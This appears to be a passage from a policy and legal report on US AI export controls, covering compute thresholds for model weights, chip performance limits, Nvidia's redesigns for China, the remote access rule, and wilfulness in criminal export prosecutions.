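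Other governments have used thresholds in ways closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. The Act does not prohibit the developer from sending the weights abroad.

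California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. These laws and a similar one in Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). GovAI describes the California law as a way to gather evidence about risks for future policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices.

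A mistaken classification has more serious consequences under 4E091 than under a disclosure law. Suppose a company trains a harmless video generator with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Under a disclosure law, it has to write documents about a model that did not need them, and the regulator learns that the model is harmless. Under 4E091, the company would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. If the company sent them anyway, knowing this was illegal, it would have committed a crime.

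Disclosure can still be burdensome. Sacks made his remarks while opposing a proposed federal safety threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said could burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. The consequences of exceeding a threshold can also grow after a legislature adopts it. California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state attaches heavier duties to its 10^26 threshold, mistakes near that threshold will matter more there too.

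If 4E091's compute threshold had missed a model that warranted control, the developer could have sent the weights to a buyer in most countries without a licence under the entry, and no later review could have brought that copy back. When a disclosure law misses a model, the public learns less about it, and later than it should.

### Possible replacements

Better measures have begun to appear, as BIS expected, though each has weaknesses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pre-training methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same result with half the operations, its operation count falls but its loss does not change.

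In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. He added that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网科技. Compute has only some of these problems. 4E091 counted later training, so developers could not have avoided the threshold by moving work to reinforcement learning unless it was more efficient. Developers also have little reason to waste operations, whereas Kaplan thinks they could worsen the loss figure while giving up almost nothing.

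Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers themselves, but measuring them requires testing the finished model. That is a serious drawback for a law on training, which has to apply before the model exists. It matters less for an export control, because a developer usually has a finished model that it could test before sending the weights to a customer. BIS would then have had to specify the tests and make sure that exporters tried hard enough to reveal what their models could do, since an exporter that wanted to avoid a licence would have had reason to test badly.

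## How chips are classified by performance, and data centres by total computing power

BIS classifies AI chips by how fast they can calculate. Speed is a property of the finished chip, so the manufacturer knows it before the first sale, usually prints it on a data sheet, and can pay a laboratory to confirm it. Manufacturers can also redesign chips to stay under a limit. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, did this with its products for China after BIS set its first limits in 2022, and BIS had to rewrite the test a year later. BIS has since written limits on the total computing power that a country or customer may obtain.

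### Total processing performance and performance density

The EAR measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations a second × bit length of the operations**

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 1,600. Many chips work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length puts the two speeds on the same scale. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

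The technical notes define the rate as twice the number of multiply-accumulates a second, so each one counts as two operations. BIS stated this rule explicitly for chips but only implied it in its example for 4E091. The rate is a theoretical peak for ordinary calculations. Exporters do not use the figure Nvidia often advertises, which is twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip zeros in suitable data.

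The second measure is performance density:

**performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the area of the logic dies made with three-dimensional transistors, which manufacturers adopted at about the 16-nanometre generation. Without a density test, a buyer who could not get one large chip could buy several small ones made with the same technology and link them.

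Nvidia's specifications give the following results for three of its data-centre chips. The H20's density is calculated on the assumption that it uses the same die as the H100.

| Chip | Peak rate (trillions a second) | Bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

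### The limits in 3A090 and 4A090

A chip falls under 3A090 if it matches any row of the next table. The limits are those that BIS restated in January 2025.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

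The A100 and the H100 fall under 3A090.a on either of its tests. The H20 falls under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is below 3.2. Its large die helps keep it out of 3A090.b, because the same performance from a die of 700 square millimetres would give a density of 3.4 and bring the chip under that paragraph. A manufacturer can therefore keep a chip below the density threshold by making the die larger than the chip needs.

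If a maker neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, 3A090.b does not cover it, and 3A090.a covers it only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. This exclusion applies mainly to graphics cards for video games.

Entry 4A090 applies the same limits to computers, circuit boards and components. A server falls under 4A090.a if it contains a chip that meets the limits in 3A090.a, and under 4A090.b if it contains one that meets the limits in 3A090.b.

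Under the AI Diffusion Rule, items in the .a paragraphs needed a licence for every destination, while items in the .b paragraphs needed one only for several dozen countries that BIS regards as security risks. An exporter could send some of the less powerful items to China under a licence exception after notifying BIS. Officials reviewing the notice were to check whether the chip's TPP exceeded 2,800 or its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write data) exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second, and whether the buyer planned to combine the chips in a cluster.

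BIS has since changed the surrounding rules several times, but apparently not these limits. In February 2025, it corrected the entry's table of licence requirements (BIS, 2025). The remote access rule of November 2026 ended the worldwide requirement and restored the earlier list of countries, with five additions. Morrison Foerster list no change to the limits among its effects.

### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

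A chip met the original test of October 2022 if it both had computing power of at least 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The data-transfer condition reflected how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which constantly send each other intermediate results.

A chip needed to fail only one condition to avoid the controls. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data-transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with a rate of 400 instead of the H100's 900. Both kept essentially the full computing power of the originals for AI training. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that the bureau learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly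 comparable" ability to train AI models.

BIS responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which replaced the old paragraph 3A090.a with simpler paragraphs .a and .b. This removed the data-transfer condition, so the A800 and H800 fell under 3A090.a on computing power alone.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. It has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its data-transfer rate is back at 900 gigabytes a second, and its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory bandwidth matters most when a trained model generates text, because the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each new token or batch of tokens. The H20 is therefore much worse than the H100 for training models but can be competitive for running them.

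Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so it fell under 3A090.a even though it was not a data-centre product. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090D, whose TPP of about 4,708 is below the threshold.

In April 2025 the government stopped relying on the published limits for the H20 and told Nvidia directly that exports of the chip to China needed a licence. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or data-transfer rate. In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences.

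All of these redesigns were legal. Because the limits were published, Nvidia knew exactly what it could sell without a licence. In each case it reduced the feature that BIS measured and kept as much of everything else as it could. The 2022 test was especially easy to avoid because a chip had to miss only one of its two conditions, and Nvidia chose the one that mattered least to its customers. The 2023 test is harder to avoid because a chip has to stay within several limits instead of just one.

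The limits still affected Chinese buyers, who need almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100 and have to pay for the extra electricity, space and networking. BIS had set the limits at a level that allowed a chip like the H20, so the chip's existence does not mean the control failed. But the limits did not restrain the H20's usefulness for running models, which developers came to do more of as they adopted reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

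### The licensing policy for H200-class chips

The next change made it easier to sell stronger chips to China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee, according to an analysis on JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, put the policy into the regulations. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has:

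- a TPP of less than 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,920 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently chose the limits to fit existing products, since the MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit. That limit is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 at which 3A090.a covers a chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in its press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

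BIS attached conditions that make redesigning chips less attractive. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers for use in the United States. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and so no allowance. Exporters must also explain any changes to a chip's specifications since its launch. BIS's summary of the rule limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

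Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, data-transfer rate and amount of memory. The laboratory must also have its headquarters there and no financial interest in the sale. Applicants also have to show that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. They must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

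The policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that reexports, exports from abroad and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. Sales to a Chinese company's sites in other countries face the same presumption. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of obtaining H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, although American officials could inspect the Malaysian site more easily. The conditions on testing and American supply do not explain this difference, because BIS could have applied them to both sites.

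### Chips presumed to fall under 3A090.a

A chip's TPP is easy for its designer to establish but much harder for the factory that makes it. Most chip designers, including Nvidia, send their designs to a separate manufacturer called a foundry, which etches the circuits onto silicon. Another company may then package the dies, mounting and connecting them in a finished chip. A foundry that ships a controlled chip without a licence can break the law even though another company designed it.

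In January 2025 BIS described several ways a dishonest designer could mislead a foundry. The designer could understate the chip's performance. The foundry might be unable to check, because estimating performance from the design file is difficult and its contract may forbid it to analyse the file. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but now found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the limits in 3A090. A designer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company combine them into a product that exceeded the limits.

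BIS therefore added a presumption. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, roughly one of the 16-nanometre generation or later, the EAR treat the chip as a 3A090.a item for data centres unless the company can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

1. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or meets the criteria for an authorised designer.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed destinations, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.)
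3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

BIS preferred these tests because a foundry can apply them. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

An exporter normally classifies its own product and needs no special evidence to conclude that an entry does not cover it. Here the foundry must first obtain specified evidence, and a low TPP does not qualify. Suppose a start-up that BIS has neither approved nor authorised designs a laptop processor with 35 billion transistors and a TPP of 800. That is half the TPP at which 3A090 begins to apply, but the foundry must treat the processor as a 3A090.a chip until the start-up gains approved or authorised status.

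The presumption therefore covers some harmless chips to make lying less useful. BIS had reason to worry about lying. It reported "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and in the same month it added 16 companies in China and Singapore to its Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The burden falls mainly on small and new designers, since large ones with a record of compliance can get onto the approved list.

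In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome for chip designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers without approved or authorised status, and the location of a designer's parent company can also matter. BIS wanted more oversight of companies that design chips in those countries and have them made elsewhere.

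### Limits on quantities

Entries 3A090 and 4A090 classify each chip separately, however many a customer buys. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100's, but it stays outside 4A090 because no chip in it meets a limit. The AI Diffusion Rule was aimed mainly at large clusters, so BIS added limits on total quantities. Under the regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, applicants had to add up the TPP of every chip to get the aggregate TPP.

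BIS gave each country outside the listed and arms-embargoed groups an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. All chips installed under ordinary licences over the three years counted towards it, except those that had worn out or left the country. A government that promised to protect the chips in line with American interests could have its country's allocation doubled.

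Other limits applied to individual companies. Here they are with their equivalents in H100s:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

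An approved national operator was a data-centre company that had accepted BIS's security conditions for a particular country. Its chips did not count towards the country's allocation, and several such operators could work in one country. BIS said it had set each operator's limit by studying the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters would grow. It aimed to keep each operator about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the leading developers.

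Companies from the listed destinations could get a broader approval covering data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power in the listed destinations, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

BIS explained the operators' limits better than it explained the country allocation. Every country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, whether it was India, with more than 1.4 billion people, or Malta, with about half a million. A uniform figure was predictable and spared BIS from ranking governments. But the risk of diversion does not depend on reaching that exact number, and a large economy would have hit the limit through ordinary business long before a small one. India could have obtained more through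 approved operators, which BIS wanted because those operators had to meet its security standards.

BIS deleted these allocations along with 4E091, without ever having enforced them.

### Computing power supplied to Chinese companies from abroad

The remote access rule replaced limits on whole countries with a limit on certain customers. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and that it brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

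Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed destination. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

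An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a company serves a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Jakarta and another 400 in Bangkok. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, but if the two are linked, their combined 12.7 million exceeds the limit. Most large cloud companies connect their data centres to some extent, so many will have to decide how much sharing makes two sites one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computers for Chinese and other restricted customers separate from the rest.

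The total also depends on whether customers are counted separately or together. In the preamble, BIS refers in some places to access for "an entity" and in others to access for "companies". If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither customer reaches the limit alone, but together they exceed it. Adding them together is safer for the operator, because BIS is concerned about the total capacity available to companies from these countries.

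The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if somebody deliberately ignores the facts. A chip seller who learns that most of a new data centre's customers are Chinese cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how many chips they will use. BIS expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them.

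The duty can also arise after the export. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and two years later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of controlled American parts does not apply, so an American chip stays under the rule after somebody builds it into a foreign server.

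The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exception depends on how the customer uses the chips rather than on their TPP, and the operator may find that use hard to observe. A Chinese retailer could use 5,000 H100s abroad to recommend products without the operator needing a licence, but the operator would need one if the retailer switched 1,000 of them to training a language model.

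### The dispute over earlier deployments

Many data centres were already serving Chinese companies when the rule appeared. BIS gave those above the limit 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The disagreement is about what the law required before that date. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Companies relied on that advice when they built data centres for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster report that BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind.

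BIS might argue from a passage in the preamble that some of them already needed a licence. BIS write there that the existing rules require a licence to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" arms-embargoed destinations or Macau. If a Malaysian operator ordered chips to fill a contract with a Chinese customer, BIS could say that the supplier exported them for that customer. The 2009 advice would not fully answer this argument, because it concerned the service of supplying computing power and not the earlier shipment of the chips. Some deployments might also have broken the older controls on support for weapons programmes or military intelligence.

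The companies have good arguments in reply. The Malaysian operator kept ownership and possession of the chips, and the Chinese customer only used them, which BIS had said was outside the regulations. BIS also describes its rule as "establishing new rules" and "new restrictions", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the same conduct had always needed a licence. It also offered existing data centres time to apply, which suggests that it was changing the law for them. The companies' position is stronger for ordinary rentals than for a data centre built around a single Chinese customer and filled with chips that customer chose.

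The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

### Computing power and training compute are different quantities

TPP measures how much a group of chips can do in a second, while the threshold in 4E091 was the total amount of work done over a whole training run. To get from one to the other, one has to know how long the chips run, the bit length of the operations, and the share of the peak rate that the chips reach in practice, which engineers call utilisation. For a run of 10^26 operations:

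**time in seconds = (10^26 × bit length) ÷ (aggregate TPP × 10^12 × utilisation)**

With 16-bit operations and a utilisation of 40 percent, a reasonable figure for a large run, 12 million TPP would take 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years. The same formula gives these times for other quantities:

| Aggregate TPP | H100s | Time with 16-bit operations | Time with 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
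| 12 million | 758 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 790 million | 49,900 | 59 days | 29 days |
| 5,064 million | 319,900 | 9 days | 5 days |

The last column differs because TPP includes the bit length and 4E091 ignored it. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations can do twice as many operations in the same time with the same TPP. Its model would have reached the 4E091 threshold in half the time, although its chips would have counted the same as before under a limit on TPP.

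The country allocation alone would not have kept a country from training a 4E091 model, because a country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS expected the allocation to let companies develop "any AI models short of the frontier", so it must have expected the frontier to be well above 10^26 operations by 2027.

A limit on TPP doesn't take into account how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for five hours exceeds the limit of 12 million TPP, though at 40 percent utilisation the chips perform fewer than 10^22 operations. Another company could rent 700 for ten years, perform almost 9 × 10^25 operations and never reach the limit. This makes the limit much easier for an operator to apply than 4E091, because the operator can count the chips assigned to a customer on the day it signs the contract,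 without knowing how long a training run will last or what the customer did on other computers. But the count is a poor guide to the model that results. Training the Chinese model Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and a company could perform that many on 757 rented H100s in just under four months without needing a licence under the new limit.

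## What the government must prove in a criminal export case

Exporting controlled chips or weights without a required licence violates the EAR even if the exporter made an honest mistake about the classification. It is a crime only if the exporter acted wilfully. In a prosecution under 4E091, the government would therefore have had to prove both that the training compute reached 10^26 operations and that the defendant acted wilfully when exporting the weights.

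### The offence and its penalties

Section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Penalties*, sets out ECRA's offences and punishments. Violating ECRA, the EAR or the terms of a licence is unlawful, as is causing, attempting or conspiring to commit a violation. The section then lists ten specific acts. The broadest is doing anything the EAR prohibit or failing to do anything they require. Others include lying to the government in connection with an export, acting with intent to evade the rules, and failing to keep required records.

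For an ordinary export of weights, the government would have had to prove that:

1. the weights met the description in 4E091;
2. the defendant exported, reexported or transferred them;
3. the transfer needed a licence that the defendant did not have; and
4. the defendant acted wilfully.

A person can commit the crime without any weights leaving the country. An engineer who starts an illegal upload that a firewall blocks may be guilty of an attempt, and two colleagues who agree to send the file may be guilty of conspiracy even if neither starts the upload. Someone who helps commit the offence is punishable in the same way. The criminal provision puts "willfully" before "commits", "attempts" and "conspires" but not before "aids and abets". The omission probably makes little difference, because federal courts ordinarily require a helper to know about the crime and intend to help it succeed.

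The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties, which do not require wilfulness:

| | Criminal case | Civil case |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Wilfulness | None, unless the rule in question requires one |
| Who decides | Normally a jury | Commerce, after offering a hearing |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Other consequences | Up to 20 years in prison for an individual; forfeiture of property | Loss of licences; a ban on exporting |

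Congress set the fixed civil amount at $300,000 in 2018. Commerce adjusts it for inflation, and the figure in the table took effect in January 2025. Older guidance, such as Stony Brook University's page listing $308,901, can therefore be out of date. If a lab sold a copy of its weights for $5 million without a required licence, the maximum civil fine would be $10 million. A transfer between a lab and its own foreign subsidiary is harder to value because it may involve no payment.

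Forfeiture can cover the exported technology, the proceeds of the sale and property used to commit the offence. The Commerce Department can also bar a convicted person from exporting for up to ten years.

### Knowing that the conduct is unlawful

ECRA does not define "wilfully", and the leading decisions on export crimes concern two older statutes. The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons and other military items on the State Department's Munitions List. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict trade during a national emergency, and it was the legal authority for the EAR from 2001 until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. IEEPA's criminal provision has almost the same wording as ECRA's and the same maximum penalties, so the IEEPA decisions are the closest precedents.

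Courts in both lines of cases start from *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about a federal firearms statute. Bryan had other people buy pistols in Ohio, promised them he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. He clearly knew he was breaking the law, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew gun dealers needed a federal licence. The Court upheld his conviction because wilfulness required only knowledge that his conduct was unlawful.

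In two earlier cases, the Court had required more: the government had to prove that the defendant knew of the particular legal duty. *Cheek* (1991) concerned income tax, and *Ratzlaf* (1994) concerned splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank's duty to report those above $10,000. The Court required this proof because those laws were technical enough to catch people who thought they were doing nothing wrong. Export defendants often argue that their cases are more like tax cases than gun-dealing cases.

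Seyed Mousavi was prosecuted under IEEPA after agreeing, for $50,000, to help a Kuwaiti company set up businesses in Iran, in breach of the US embargo. He argued that the government had to prove he knew about the licensing rules. Ikuta (2010), in *United States v. Mousavi*, rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit, holding that it was enough for the government to prove he knew he was acting unlawfully. The jury could infer this knowledge from the income he had hidden on his tax return and from his travel business, which had to route trips to Iran through other countries because of the embargo. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) also found no reversible error in the instructions on wilfulness in the IEEPA case of Jalal Hajavi, who had sent construction equipment abroad for reexport to Iran.

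Most appeal courts take the same view of the Arms Export Control Act. John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering in Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma devices. He took project data to China and let two foreign graduate students use controlled material, although his university's export officer had warned him about the controls. Roth asked the judge to instruct jurors to acquit him unless he knew the items were on the Munitions List. Martin (2011), in *United States v. Roth*, held for the Sixth Circuit that the government only had to prove Roth knew his actions were unlawful. Martin reasoned that exporting military technology takes education and unusual access, so an uninformed citizen is unlikely to do it by accident.

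The D.C. Circuit reached the same result in 2019, and Mondaq's *DC Circuit Weighs In on Issue of Willfulness in Prosecutions* lists earlier decisions from several other circuits that agree. One of those decisions concerned Brian Bishop, an American diplomat. According to the law firm Williams Mullen, he had packed more than 7,000 rounds of ammunition among the belongings that a government contractor was shipping to Jordan for him.

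The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, requires prosecutors to prove more. In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia by way of Saudi Arabia. He hid the destination because he believed the United States had an embargo on military exports to Indonesia, but it had ended two years earlier. Prosecutors charged him under the Arms Export Control Act because the State Department considered the scopes to be "manufactured to military specifications" and therefore to require a licence. The court reversed his conviction in *United States v. Pulungan* (Easterbrook, 2009) because there was too little evidence that he knew the scopes needed one. It did not accept his intent to evade the expired embargo as intent to break the licensing rule.

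*Pulungan* is weaker as a precedent because the government conceded that a defendant must know both the relevant facts and the legal rules, and the court did not decide whether that concession was correct. But the same court later adopted part of that requirement. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Dobek* (2015), it held that the trial judge should have required proof that the defendant knew the exported articles were on the control list. It still upheld the conviction because the evidence overwhelmingly showed that Dobek had exported a part for a military aircraft that he knew was under embargo.

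The Ninth Circuit has been less consistent about the EAR. In 2011 it ruled against Zhi Yong Guo, who had hidden cameras in shoes in his suitcase and argued that the regulations were too vague. Burns (2011), a lawyer who writes about export law, noted that the court relied partly on the government's duty to prove that Guo knew the law. Hurwitz (2023), in *United States v. Shih*, quoted the *Guo* decision as requiring the government to prove the defendant knew the export needed a licence, which is more than *Mousavi* requires.

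*Mousavi* is the better authority on what "wilfully" means because the court had to decide that question. In *Guo* and *Shih*, the court was explaining why the EAR were clear enough. Still, a defendant could fairly object if a court upheld a complicated entry because prosecutors must prove knowledge of the licence requirement, and then excused them from proving it.

### "Knowledge" under the EAR

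Where a rule in the EAR mentions "knowledge", the term includes awareness that something is highly probable. One such rule prohibits storing, using, selling or moving an item with knowledge that somebody has exported it illegally or is about to.

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" does not lower the standard for a crime. Suppose a cloud provider thinks it very likely that a customer will send controlled weights to India without a licence, and asks no questions. The provider may have "knowledge" under the EAR and owe a civil penalty for helping, but to convict it, the government would still have to prove that it acted wilfully.

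Criminal courts have a narrower doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Not every court has settled whether wilful blindness is enough for an export crime. Lynch (2013), in *United States v. Wu*, left the question open under the Arms Export Control Act.

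The basic licence requirement in 4E091 contained no knowledge element, so an exporter could violate it without knowing that training had passed 10^26 operations.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge decides what the words of a technical entry mean, and the jury decides whether the item fits them. The judge's interpretation can matter a great deal, as it did in *Shih*. Yi-Chi Shih and his colleagues had an American factory make microwave chips and then allegedly shipped them to China. The relevant entries covered chips "rated for operation" above certain frequencies and power levels. After the jury convicted Shih, the trial judge acquitted him on the count of exporting without a licence. Relying on engineers' testimony, the judge concluded that a chip was "rated" only after someone had tested it, and nobody had tested these before export.

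The Ninth Circuit reinstated the verdict. Judge Hurwitz found that dictionaries usually define "rated" as "designed", and that expert witnesses cannot settle the legal meaning of a regulation. He added that the trial judge's reading would have created a "gaping loophole", because an exporter could simulate a chip's performance, ship the chip and test it only on arrival.

Under 4E091, a judge would have decided whether "operations" included the computation a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning, and the jury would have decided how many operations the developer performed. If the total was 9 × 10^25 without that computation and 1.05 × 10^26 with it, the judge's ruling could have settled the case. Prosecutors could have cited *Shih* and argued that excluding it would let developers move more of their training outside the count. The defence could have relied on the rule of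 lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Mousavi also invoked the rule, but the Ninth Circuit found nothing ambiguous in the Iran regulations. The notes to 4E091 were much less clear about whether computation used to write answers counted.

The jury must decide whether an item was controlled, and the government cannot settle that question by classifying the item after it was exported. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. In June 2006 they exported two models of phase shifter, a component that adjusts the timing of radio waves. The Commerce Department had classified the parts as dual-use items in 2002, but a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer a year later that they belonged under the State Department's controls. The State Department ruled on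 one model 18 months after the export, and on the other only before trial. The trial judge nevertheless told jurors not to question the State Department's determinations.

The First Circuit vacated the convictions on those two counts. Lynch held that the government had to prove to the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the parts were on the Munitions List when they were exported, because this was an element of the offence. The jury could not simply accept an official's later decision that they were.

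Wu and Wei lost their challenge to the convictions involving the Commerce Control List. The trial judge had given a similar instruction on the IEEPA charges, which concerned converters exported in breach of the EAR. Lynch thought this instruction was also wrong if it referred to Commerce's later determination, but found any error harmless because the list entry covered converters rated to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. The manufacturer's published specifications matched that range, and the defendants did not dispute them. The court upheld 15 of Wu's 17 convictions and 11 of Wei's 13.

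In a case about weights, a BIS official could therefore have explained how the bureau counted operations, but the judge could not have told jurors to adopt a total that BIS calculated after the export. A BIS ruling issued before the export might have had more force. Lynch distinguished two earlier cases in which juries had to accept government designations because officials had made them before the defendants acted.

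### Vagueness and fair notice

The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it prohibits and to guide the officials who enforce it. Wu and Wei argued that the Munitions List failed this test because it described the controlled parts in general terms, without technical limits. Lynch rejected the argument because the defendants ran a large business that sought military customers, they could have asked the government for a classification, and suppliers had warned them that the phase shifters were on the list. The wilfulness requirement also protects exporters who make honest mistakes.

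Quoting the Supreme Court, Lynch wrote that a law is vague when "it is unclear as to what fact must be proved", not when the fact is hard to prove. This distinction matters for any rule based on a number. For example, the legal minimum of 18 inches for a shotgun barrel is not vague, even though two police officers might measure the same barrel differently and disagree about whether it is too short.

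The threshold of 10^26 operations passes the vagueness test. Missing records might make a developer's operations hard to count, but that is a problem of evidence. Doubt about whether abandoned training steps count is more serious, because it concerns what the government must prove. But courts usually ask whether a law is vague as applied to the defendant's own conduct. A developer whose total was 3 × 10^26 under any reading of the rule could not have complained that it was unclear for a developer at 1.02 × 10^26.

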